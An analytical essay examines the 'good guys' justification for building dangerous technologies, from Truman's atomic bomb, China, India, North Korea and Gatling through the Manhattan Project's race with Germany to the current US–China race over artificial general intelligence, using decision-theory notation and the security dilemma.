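# The "good guys" justification for building dangerous technology, and why every party claims it

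## What the justification claims and who has made it

The good-guys justification is the argument that a party may, or even must, build a dangerous technology because it will use the technology defensively or well, while a rival would not. States and companies that build dangerous weapons and technologies usually say that they build for defence, or that someone worse would otherwise get there first, and rarely say that they want to harm or dominate anyone. Governments have used the justification for nuclear weapons since 1945, and companies that develop artificial intelligence now use it for their own systems, but their rivals use it too.

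### Four governments and an inventor

President Truman addressed the United States by radio on 9 August 1945, three days after an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima and the same day another fell on Nagasaki. In *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference*, Truman (1945) said that the country's enemies had also been looking for the bomb, had come close to finding it, and would have brought disaster on all civilisation if they had found it first. "We thank God that it has come to us, instead of to our enemies," he said, and he prayed for guidance in its use. He said the United States, Britain and Canada would keep the secret until someone found a way to control the bomb, and would act as its trustees until then.

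Truman's reason for building the bomb was the race against Germany, but Germany had surrendered in May, before the bombs were dropped on Japan. He justified using them by saying that Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor without warning and had starved and executed prisoners, and that the bomb would shorten the war and save American lives. A listener could easily have taken his reasons for building the bomb and for using it as a single case.

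China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. On the same day the Government of the People's Republic of China (1964) declared that American threats had forced it to develop nuclear weapons, that they were for defence, and that it aimed to break the existing powers' monopoly and eventually eliminate such weapons. It pointed to American submarines with nuclear missiles in the Taiwan Strait, and it dismissed the partial test ban treaty of 1963 as a fraud that protected the countries already armed. It also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, a promise Truman had not made, and added that "the Chinese people can be trusted." The leadership in Beijing now saw the United States, which had called itself a trustee of the bomb in 1945, as a blackmailer. Johnson (1964), in *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device*, replied that the test had surprised nobody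 in Washington and that American defence planning had already allowed for it.

By 1998 India was justifying its own nuclear tests by pointing to China. On the day of the first tests that May, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton that a nuclear state on India's borders had attacked India in 1962 and had since helped another neighbour acquire the bomb in secret. He meant China and Pakistan but named neither. He assured Clinton that the tests endangered no country that wished India no harm. Someone leaked the letter, which led to a public quarrel with China, according to Outlook India's *Rogue Letter*.

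North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear forces in September 2022. According to the summary in the state news agency's announcement, *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (KCNA, 2022), the country opposes all war, including nuclear war, and keeps its weapons to defend its sovereignty and prevent war in Korea and Northeast Asia. In *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, Davenport (2022) quotes a promise that North Korea, "as a responsible nuclear weapons state", will not pass weapons or nuclear material to others. She adds that North Korea has previously helped other states with illicit nuclear work and missiles.

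Inventors made similar arguments long before the nuclear age. Richard Gatling patented a hand-cranked machine gun in 1862. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* (2025) quotes a letter he wrote twelve years after the American Civil War, explaining why he had invented it. In 1861 he had watched troops leave Indianapolis and come back wounded, sick or dead, and most of the dead had died of disease. He reasoned that if one man with such a gun could do the work of a hundred, it would "supersede the necessity of large armies" and expose far fewer men to battle or sickness.

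Gatling had a product to sell when he gave this recollection, and his conduct fits it badly. American Heritage reports that during the Civil War he offered the gun to anyone who would buy it, including the Confederacy. In August 1877 his company urged a railroad president to arm himself against rioters, according to a letter posted on the blog Harry's Place in *One Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (2013). Armies did not shrink either, and those of the First World War were certainly far larger than any Gatling had seen leaving Indianapolis. American Heritage repeats an estimate by George Chinn, who wrote a history of the machine gun for the US Navy, that machine guns caused 92 per cent of casualties in that war. That figure is hard to believe, since historians usually give artillery the largest share. Gatling may still have believed his own account of 1861.

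### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Inevitability: someone will build the technology anyway.
2. Threat: it would be dangerous in the rival's hands.
3. Merit: we would use it well, and would go on doing so.
4. Net effect: our building it leaves the world safer than our abstaining.

The conclusion is that the speakers may build the technology. Some go further and conclude that they must. This requires a stronger fourth premise, that abstaining would leave people in such danger that no decent person could choose it. Truman came close to this when he said that his government had "felt compelled" to do the work.

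Speakers seldom argue all four premises with equal care. Truman focused mostly on inevitability and threat, describing the race and what losing it would have meant. For merit, he offered the trusteeship, the prayer, and one piece of evidence. He called Hiroshima a military base and said the target was chosen to spare civilians as far as possible, but Hiroshima was a city, and most of the people who died there were civilians.

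In the later statements, China and India based their claim of inevitability on other countries' refusal to give up the bomb. They could not say that a race was still open, because those countries already had it. The Government of the People's Republic of China said that China would not have needed nuclear weapons if the world had accepted complete prohibition. Vajpayee made much the same argument to parliament on 27 May 1998, saying that a positive response to India's earlier disarmament proposals would have made the tests unnecessary (Disarmament Diplomacy, *India Nuclear Tests, 11 & 13 May*, 1998). This premise is weaker than Truman's, because other countries keeping their weapons doesn't mean that one more country has to have them, and each country that arms itself gives the next one the same excuse.

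The Chinese also argued that their having the bomb would reduce the danger overall, which most people who use this justification assume without arguing for it. They said that countries with a nuclear monopoly grow haughty, and that once their opponents have the bomb too, nuclear blackmail loses its force and a general prohibition becomes more likely. North Korean legislators made a narrower claim. Vorontsov, a Korea specialist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, quotes them as aiming to reduce the risk of nuclear war by publishing their rules for using nuclear weapons, so that other nuclear states do not misjudge them.

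A little notation shows why the fourth premise needs its own defence. Count the harm as zero if nobody builds. Let $p$ be the chance that the rival builds if we abstain, and $q$ the chance that it builds if we go ahead. Write $R$ for the expected harm if the rival alone has the technology, $U$ if we alone have it, and $B$ if both of us do. Building leaves the world safer only if

$$qB + (1-q)U < pR$$

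Inevitability means that $p$ is close to 1, threat means that $R$ is large, and merit means that $U$ is small. None of this determines $q$ or $B$.

If building first would shut the rival out completely, then $q=0$, the comparison is between $U$ and $pR$, and the first three premises come close to settling it. Shutting rivals out looked possible for a while in August 1945, because three friendly governments had the secret and meant to keep it. If the rival will build whatever we do, then $p$ and $q$ are both 1 and $U$ drops out of the inequality, so how well we would behave as the only holder no longer matters. The justification then depends on whether two holders are safer than one bad one, or $B<R$, as the Chinese government asserted in 1964. Our good character may still help to lower $B$, but $B$ also depends on the rival's conduct, the chance of accidents and how each side behaves in a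 crisis. In a worse case, our programme frightens the rival into starting its own, which makes $q$ larger than $p$.

Gatling's argument seems to fit this scheme poorly because it relied only on the net effect. He thought the gun would save lives whoever held it. He named no rival and did not claim to be a better owner than anyone else, which would have been hard to do while selling to any buyer.

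### Defence, benevolence and deterrence

The justification takes two forms. The defensive form is "only to protect ourselves". Vajpayee used it when he told parliament that India's nuclear weapons were "weapons of self-defence" and that India did not intend to use them for aggression. The benevolent form is "better us than them", and Truman's thanks to God are an especially clear example.

Two neighbours can both truthfully say that they arm only to protect themselves, but at most one of them can truthfully claim to be the better holder. A speaker who uses the defensive form also has to grant it to others. When the Government of the People's Republic of China called self-defence the right of every sovereign state, that included the United States. Truman's claim, by contrast, was exclusive. He thought the bomb too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world, and he concluded that only three named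 countries should hold it.

In practice, speakers move from one form to the other. The Chinese statement is mostly about defence, but it also presents the bomb as an encouragement to revolutionary peoples everywhere and a contribution to world peace. Vajpayee spoke of India's sense of responsibility and, in the next sentence, of self-defence. This matters because evidence for the modest claim does little to support the ambitious one, since a country may have excellent reasons to fear its neighbour and still handle a dangerous technology badly.

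Deterrence is a separate argument that people often confuse with both forms. To deter an attack, a government needs its adversary to believe that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. The government does not have to be good or be thought good, and a reputation for ruthlessness may even help.

North Korea's laws show the difference. A 2013 law described the country's weapons as "just means for defense" against American policy and threats. In APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, the South Korean scholar Jun Bong-geun notes that legislators deleted this explanation in 2022. They replaced it with a much fuller account of when North Korea would use its weapons, listing five sets of circumstances that Jun thinks are broad enough to cover almost any crisis. Davenport quotes one provision, for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the leader's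 command of the forces, and reads it as a way to deter a strike on the leadership. If it works, this deterrent doesn't depend on Kim Jong Un being a responsible man.

The parliament nevertheless kept the word "responsible", and SpaceWar reports that North Korean officials were still using it in September 2025, when they rejected the authority of the international nuclear inspectorate. Deterrence does not require a state to claim that it is good, but the claim is useful to a state that wants other governments to accept its arsenal and not just fear it. A critic who shows that the claim is false therefore does not weaken the case for deterrence.

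### How both sides can believe it

Suppose two rivals both make the whole argument, each calling itself safe and the other dangerous. Their claims contradict each other, so at least one of them must be wrong about something. It could be an honest mistake, and only about the other side. Two governments that want only safety can each be right about their own intentions and wrong about the other's. Or one may be right about both, or both may think too well of themselves.

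An outsider who hears only the statements cannot tell which of these is true. North Korea's legislators said in September 2022 that their weapons were meant to prevent war. The White House press secretary, according to Inquirer's *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*, repeated that the United States had no hostile intent towards North Korea. Specialists who read the same law also disagreed. Vorontsov, writing in Moscow, saw a response to American and South Korean pressure, including open talk in Seoul of striking first. Jun, in the APLN commentary, saw the most aggressive doctrine of any nuclear-armed state. Both have evidence, since South Korean officials did talk of pre-emption and the law does permit the early use of nuclear weapons.

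Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican theologian at Salamanca, asked in his lecture *On the Law of War* (1539) whether a war can be just on both sides. He answered that it cannot if both sides know the facts and the law, because nobody may rightly fight an opponent whose cause he knows to be just. But one side may be wrong through what theologians called invincible ignorance, an error that reasonable care would not have prevented. The war itself is then just on only one side, but good faith excuses the people who fight on the other.

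Vitoria limited this excuse. He held that a prince's belief in his own cause is not always enough, because princes usually believe in their causes and most wars would then be just on both sides. The prince must examine the grounds for war carefully and listen to those who argue against it. In a companion lecture, *On the Indians*, Vitoria gave two examples of honest error. The French held Burgundy in the sincere belief that it was theirs, although the Emperor Charles V, Vitoria's own king, had the better right. The peoples of the Americas might resist the Spaniards out of understandable fear. Both examples put Spain in the right and treat the other side as excusably mistaken. Vitoria may have been right about Burgundy, but a French theologian with the same theory would probably have said that France had the better right and Charles was honestly mistaken.

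Vitoria's answer, applied to weapons, implies that a speaker can make the claim sincerely and still be wrong. Truman could have been sincere about trusteeship but mistaken about how well his country would carry it out. The same is true of Mao's government and its promise that the Chinese people could be trusted.

There are three main explanations for why nearly everyone makes the claim. The first is mutual fear. States that want only safety can alarm each other into arming, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma. The second is bias, since people tend to judge their own side's motives more kindly than a rival's. The third is self-interest, since the claim may win the speaker votes, money or permission whether or not it is true.

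These explanations can all be true at once. In the debate of 27 May 1998, a former Indian finance minister, Palaniappan Chidambaram, accused the government of inventing a threat with the next election in mind (his remarks are in Disarmament Diplomacy). The government may have hoped for votes, but China had fought India in 1962 and had nuclear weapons. Ministers could therefore have feared a real danger, judged India's own intentions too generously, and also welcomed the effect on voters. Proof that they stood to gain would be a reason to check what they said about China, but it would not show that they were wrong.

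## Whether the weapon will be built anyway

The claim that someone will build a weapon anyway is a forecast, and historians can now check some past forecasts of this kind. The physicists who first pressed for an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one. Their warnings led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the bombs of 1945 with British and Canadian help.

### The race with Germany

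In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, drafted a warning to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), Einstein called a chain reaction in uranium almost certain in the near future. He called a bomb "conceivable", though much less certain, and said it might be too heavy for an aircraft. His only evidence about Germany, given in the last paragraph, was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments on uranium. Einstein asked for a go-between, research money and a supply of ore, but not for a bomb.

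The suspicion was right, though the evidence for it was thin. The historian Walker reports in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that two Hamburg chemists had already written to the German army about nuclear explosives, and by that autumn the army was assigning uranium research to institutes across the country.

The following March, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, used this worry to argue that Britain should start work on a bomb at once, even if it never meant to attack anyone. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told the British government that a bomb could explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. They thought about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would be enough to set off the reaction. No shelter could protect people on a large scale, so they argued that the most effective reply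 to a German bomb was the threat to use a similar one. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so Britain would be too late if it waited until Germany had the weapon. They doubted that Britain could decently use such a bomb, because the wind would carry radioactive material and kill large numbers of civilians.

They also admitted that they had no information about a German project, and that perhaps nobody in Germany had thought of the idea. Their argument rested only on the possibility of a German bomb and the likelihood that Britain would not find out in time. They were badly wrong to suppose that a separation plant could be too small to attract attention. By the end of the war, the American plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were using close to 1 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States, but German intelligence seems to have missed them.

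Frisch and Peierls feared that someone else would build the bomb, and their memorandum sped up work on it. It led to a British committee whose 1941 report, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, significantly influenced the American programme.

Germany faced the same decision and chose not to go ahead. According to Walker, German scientists had established by the end of 1941 that a reactor was feasible, and had made almost exactly as much progress as the British and Americans. A 150-page report then recommended that the army move to an industrial scale. Because Germany's military position was worsening, key materials were scarce and a bomb was a distant prospect, the army's weapons office refused, and it never reconsidered.

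Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded in June 1942 that pursuing a bomb was futile. That same month Arthur Compton, who directed the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans might be dropping fission bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that German physicists knew what he knew. The assumption was prudent, but it also supported his case for more money and speed.

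Historians still argue about how hard the Germans tried. Walker calls their effort a nuclear weapons programme. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, say that Germany never started one, because no one in Germany worked out how a bomb would function. They put the whole wartime German nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion dollars for the Manhattan Project. They think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, but might have had a few plutonium bombs ready in 1944 if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940.

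Both accounts agree that Germany never made the industrial effort, which is what the forecast was about. The estimate for mid-1940 also counts in favour of Frisch and Peierls, who wrote at almost the last moment when a German bomb was still possible. The fear of 1939 and 1940 was sincere and reasonable but turned out to be wrong. By the spring of 1942, $p$, the chance that the rival builds if we abstain, had fallen almost to zero, but nobody in Washington knew.

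### Why the work went on

Signs that Germany had no crash programme reached the Allies long before Germany surrendered. According to Popp and colleagues, Peierls went through the German physics journals during the first years of the war and found them reassuring on the whole, since leading German physicists were still publishing on other subjects. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he too thought a German bomb unlikely but could not treat the matter as closed while doubts remained. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told several congressmen that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race to some of them in the past tense.

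Two facts about a mine and an institute had helped to start the work, which continued despite a good deal of contrary intelligence. Groves could argue that a bomb in Hitler's hands would have been such a catastrophe that even a small chance of one justified a large effort. But this reasoning would have justified continuing on almost any evidence, because no intelligence service can prove that an enemy has no secret laboratory.

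The closest thing to proof came from Alsos, an intelligence unit that moved with the advancing armies to learn how close Germany was to a bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014). According to HistoryNet, the team reached Strasbourg in November 1944, as soon as Allied troops entered the city. The German scientists there would not talk, but from their papers Samuel Goudsmit, the unit's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in any reasonable time. Groves was not fully convinced until the following spring, when his men had the German scientists and their materials in custody.

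Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, resigned over the news. The Independent quotes him recalling that when he first saw, in 1939, what fission might lead to, he was afraid that someone would build a bomb, and "the thought that I would do it did not occur." He then persuaded himself to help build one. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) quotes his later account of his reasoning, which was that only an Allied bomb and the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using its own, and that the Allies need never use theirs. In old age he called this folly, because Hitler in his bunker would probably have ordered the destruction of London whatever happened to Germany afterwards.

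When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb, he asked to leave at once, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In March of that year he had heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, although he wrote this down forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. Shortly before he died, he told a writer for The New York Review of Books that the remark had shocked him but that he left because of the Alsos findings. The US Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* describes him as the only wartime Los Alamos scientist to leave for moral reasons.

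Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and *Rotblat Account* records why they stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but worried about their careers. None of these reasons involved a rival's bomb. Rotblat thought that all these scientists were a minority with a social conscience, and that most were content to let somebody else decide. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, and Popp and colleagues think that by then its cost and momentum had ruled out stopping.

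As the old fear faded, many of the project's scientists began to worry about a nuclear arms race after the war, according to Byers (2002). In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, a committee at the Chicago laboratory under the physicist James Franck described this worry in what became known as the Franck Report (Committee on Political and Social Problems, 1945). The committee argued that scientists abroad knew the basic facts, so the United States could keep its monopoly for only a few years. It also argued that without effective international control, an arms race would certainly follow once the bomb was revealed. It advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place instead.

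These scientists accepted that rivals would build the bomb, and took this as a reason for restraint. If the arms race was inevitable, they argued, the United States should delay its start for as long as possible to increase its lead (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). When Franck took their report to Washington, one of Stimson's aides told him something untrue, according to the Nuclear Museum. On 21 June, Stimson's advisory committee on the bomb concluded that the United States should use it on Japan without warning. The committee's scientific advisers, including Compton and the Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, thought no technical demonstration was likely to end the war (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

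Szilard, who had drafted the 1939 warning, made a last attempt on 17 July 1945 with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which 69 others also signed. The signatories wrote that they had worked on the bomb because the United States might suffer an atomic attack and have no defence except a counterattack, and that Germany's defeat had ended that danger. Twenty days later, an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The United States had begun the programme to deter a German atomic attack, but ended up making the first strike itself, against Japan, which had no atomic bomb.

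A defender of the premise can reply that the physicists were mistaken only about which rival would build the bomb, since the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. But that bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and Soviet scientists got the design partly from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who had earlier helped Peierls survey the German journals. They would probably have built a bomb eventually without him, but Frisch and Peierls needed a much stronger forecast than that. If a rival may have a weapon in ten or fifteen years, a government has time to look for other answers, including the international control that Franck's committee wanted.

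### If I do not, someone else will

Individuals use the premise as well. A scientist who dislikes a weapons project may join it because somebody else would take the job anyway, so refusing would change nothing. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would pursue the research more zealously.

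A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences alone, has to tell George to take the post, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong because it makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for his own actions. It also requires him to set aside a conviction he has built his life around as if it were one preference among many. The utilitarian can reply that by refusing, George would be putting his own moral purity ahead of the people the weapons might kill. Someone who agrees with Williams will think that the replacement argument can fail even when every fact in it is true.

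George does good in the job by working slowly. A government or company that builds a dangerous technology to beat a rival promises to work as fast as it can, so it can't use George's excuse. It has to show that the benefit of getting there first outweighs the harm done by hurrying.

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One form of the excuse is that a person's own share is too small to count. Glover imagines a hundred villagers about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred armed bandits. If each bandit stole one bowl, each would plainly have harmed someone. Instead, every bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit says he has harmed nobody because no villager could notice the loss of one bean. Glover divides the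 harm among those who cause it, so each bandit has done as much wrong as if he had stolen one whole lunch.

That is a good reply to the ten-thousandth employee of a weapons project. It does less against George's recruiter, because there the whole harm happens whichever chemist takes the post. For someone who cares about consequences, the recruiter's argument depends on numbers. Suppose that my joining brings the weapon forward by $m$ months, that a substitute would bring it forward by $n$ months, and that $r$ is the chance that the project finds a substitute. On average, my joining brings the weapon forward by

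$$m - rn$$

months. This is zero if a substitute is certain to turn up and is exactly as good as I am. It is negative in George's case, since $r$ is 1 and the other man is keener. If I am unusually able, or the project is short of people, it is positive, and the excuse fails.

Some of the Manhattan Project's scientists were harder to replace than others. Frisch and Peierls worked out the essentials of a bomb in a few days, and nobody in Germany worked them out in five years of war. Popp and colleagues consider that gap in understanding the greatest obstacle to a German programme. Somebody in Britain or America might well have had the idea later in 1940, but the German example suggests that able physicists could miss it for years. Rotblat's value is harder to judge. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, had persuaded Groves that Rotblat was too useful to leave in Liverpool, yet Rotblat's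 departure seven months before the first test does not seem to have delayed it.

A refusal can also influence other people if they hear about it. Security officers at Los Alamos seem to have understood this. They let Rotblat leave on condition that he told nobody why, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his refusal could hardly influence his colleagues.

Another weakness of the excuse is that it can make itself true when a whole group relies on it. Suppose each physicist at Los Alamos stayed in December 1944 because he thought the others would finish the bomb without him. Each would have been right that his own departure wouldn't stop the work, but the work would have stalled if the leading fifty had all left. The others would have carried on only because they were reasoning the same way. Rival governments can use the same circular reasoning, each building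 the weapon because it expects the other to.

### Whether China is racing

People who work on artificial intelligence use both versions of the excuse. A researcher can say that if they quit, the company would hire someone less careful. A company can say that its competitors would keep training models if it stopped, which is hard to dispute when one company acts alone. For states, the usual objection to a pause in AI development is that China would not observe it.

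In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The Manhattan Project was an unfortunate model, because the German effort it raced against never got beyond the laboratory. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title.

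Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, break down the case for racing into four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it could dominate everyone else, that a nation's safety depends on who that is, and that some rival is already racing or is likely to. They reject the last assumption, and did not think a race to AGI was under way when they wrote. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible. They also point out that one country's choices affect the other's, so an American crash programme could prompt the Chinese one it was meant to beat.

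There is also evidence that China is pursuing AGI. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, says its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's first objective. China's Politburo said in April 2023 that the country should attach importance to AGI, although the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious goal. The government would have considerable resources if it decided to race. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, estimates that the best Chinese models are now only two to three months behind the best American ones, though people once assumed the gap was more than a year. It adds that China produces about half of the world's AI researchers and builds more new electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined.

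The piece nevertheless argues that Washington has misread what China is doing, and that Chinese developers rarely try to build the best model, and instead compete on price, volume and speed to market. Zhipu earns over 60 per cent of its revenue by installing systems for businesses. MiniMax makes roughly 70 per cent of its revenue from customers abroad who pay to use its models, and Alibaba gives its Qwen models away to bring customers to its cloud service. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is consistent with this argument, since its main targets are for how widely people and industries use AI.

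The Cipher Brief article argues for a change of policy, and revenue figures cannot show what a government intends. Still, the evidence for a state-led race to AGI is weaker than the evidence for strong companies that would like to reach it. Supporters of the race story often treat the existence of such companies as proof of a state-led race. Chinese companies could build AGI for profit without any order from Beijing, so a pause by the United States alone might not prevent it. How soon they would get there is less clear. A developer that stays a few months behind by copying the leader's methods might slow down if the leader did, or it might use the time to overtake. Nobody has good evidence about which would happen.

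No one can rule out a secret Chinese programme either. American officials are in the same position as Groves at the start of 1944, and if they adopt his standard of proof, no evidence from China will ever be enough for them to slow down.

### Technologies that states have given up or slowed

Forecasts that many countries would build a weapon have been wrong before. In 1963, President Kennedy said he feared that fifteen, twenty or twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Sweden worked on a bomb and gave it up, and South Africa built six and dismantled them. Many other countries could have built nuclear weapons but chose not to, often because an ally protected them or they had signed a treaty.

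Knowing that a rival will build a weapon does not always justify building it too, as the history of biological weapons shows. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, then secretly violated it with an enormous programme. Anyone who predicted in 1969 that the Soviets would build the weapons anyway would have been right. But the United States had a nuclear arsenal and did not need biological weapons to deter anyone, and it did not restart its own programme when it learned of the Soviet one.

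Other limits have only slowed or redirected the work. Biologists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. The 1963 test ban ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but all three countries kept testing underground.

AI would be harder to restrain than any of these. Nobody made large profits from anthrax or atmospheric nuclear tests, while AI companies have paying customers and investors who expect them to gain more. Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from the other side of the world, but a data centre training a new model looks much like one serving an old model. A joint pause would therefore probably be hard to negotiate and verify, even if China had no wish to race.

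Arguments that China will build the technology anyway do not establish that it would refuse an agreement to stop. Frisch and Peierls had no way to ask Germany about its plans, because Britain and Germany were at war. American and Chinese leaders do meet, and either could offer to stop if the other also stops and accepts inspection. A refusal would be better evidence that the rival will build anyway than anything Einstein had in 1939.

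## How states that want only safety come to threaten each other

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave its neighbours less safe, and they respond with similar steps. A government can therefore correctly predict that its rival will build a weapon, even when its own actions are the reason the rival builds it.

### Fear on both sides

The political scientist John Herz named the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that it arises wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them, a condition scholars call anarchy. Each group worries that others will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to protect itself. The others then feel less secure, which "compels them to prepare for the worst." Herz thought human societies had faced this problem throughout history, and that the nuclear standoff of his own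 day was only its most extreme form.

The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield published a very similar idea in *History and Human Relations* (1951). He called the condition "Hobbesian fear", after Thomas Hobbes, the philosopher who described life without government as a war of everyone against everyone. Butterfield was most interested in why a government that feels its own fear vividly can hardly believe in the other side's. It knows that it means no harm, and overlooks that the other government can't be sure of this. Butterfield imagined two old enemies locked in a room, each with a pistol. Both would gladly throw the pistols out of the window, but neither can think of a safe way to do it.

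The American political scientist Robert Jervis explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that a government which assumes its peaceful aims are obvious will conclude that only an aggressor could object to its arms. He quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO, at which Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. Acheson said that any nation claiming to be the target should be reminded of the Biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Senator Tom Connally agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Acheson may well have been right about Stalin, but by the same reasoning he would also have judged a state that objected out of fear to be an aggressor.

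British ministers had reasoned similarly about the German navy before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that if the German fleet became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but in any quarrel the British navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. The Germans knew this well, but the British often overlooked it. Winston Churchill, as head of the Admiralty, even complained about small countries buying large warships, which he said was "sport to them" but "death to us."

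Herz and Butterfield disagreed about whether leaders could overcome their mutual suspicion. According to Wheeler's *To Put Oneself into the Other Fellow's Place* (2008), Butterfield saw no prospect of it. He thought the people inside a conflict could not see the fears of both sides, though later historians might. Herz thought adversaries could come to recognise each other's hostile behaviour as a defensive response to their own, and that the superpowers had to do so to limit their rivalry.

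Some evidence from the Cold War supports Herz. Jervis cites a 1970s survey in which 36 per cent of American military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. President Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn, after three years in office, that many Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American attack. But these changes of mind took decades, and Wheeler reports that after the Cold War Herz increasingly doubted that the United States could ease the dilemma.

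In Butterfield's locked room, even a man who fully understands Hobbesian fear doesn't know whether the other man is afraid or is waiting for him to disarm.

### How much trust a state needs

The security dilemma had less influence than it deserved until Jervis took it up in the mid-1970s, according to CESRAN's *The Perceptions of Robert Jervis*. Jervis compared the problem to the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one runs after a rabbit, he eats a little and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, so none has a reason to leave unless he suspects that another will.

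Suppose two states each decide whether to build a weapon, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below give the value of each outcome to the state making the choice.

| | The other abstains | The other arms |
|---|---|---|
| **The state abstains** | 4 | 0 |
| **The state arms** | 3 | 2 |

A security seeker is a state that arms only because it fears attack. It prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, including being the only one armed, and its worst outcome is to be unarmed against an armed rival.

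Let $s$ be the chance that the other state abstains. Abstaining is then worth $4s$ on average, and arming is worth $3s + 2(1-s)$, or $2+s$. Abstaining is better only if

$$4s > 2 + s, \quad \text{that is, } s > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

So a state that likes mutual restraint best must still be more than two-thirds sure of the other before it can afford to abstain.

Suppose that each state is a security seeker but believes there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is an aggressor, which would arm whatever anyone else did. Then $s$ can't be higher than 0.6, even if each is certain that a peaceful rival would abstain. Both states arm, although each understands its own motives and calculates correctly, and each gets 2 when it could have had 4.

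Smaller suspicions can have the same effect, because each state also has to consider what the other suspects. If there is only a 20 per cent chance that the rival is an aggressor, but also a 20 per cent chance that a peaceful rival will arm out of fear, the chance that the rival abstains is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, which is just too low.

Each state now sees that the other has armed. Neither should change its estimate of the other's character, since with these beliefs a security seeker and an aggressor would both have armed. But a government that believes, like Acheson, that a peaceful rival would have had no reason to arm will take the other's weapons as proof of aggression. Its estimate of the chance that the other is an aggressor will rise from 40 per cent to near certainty, when it should have stayed at 40. In later rounds, that government will be much harder to persuade that its rival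 is peaceful.

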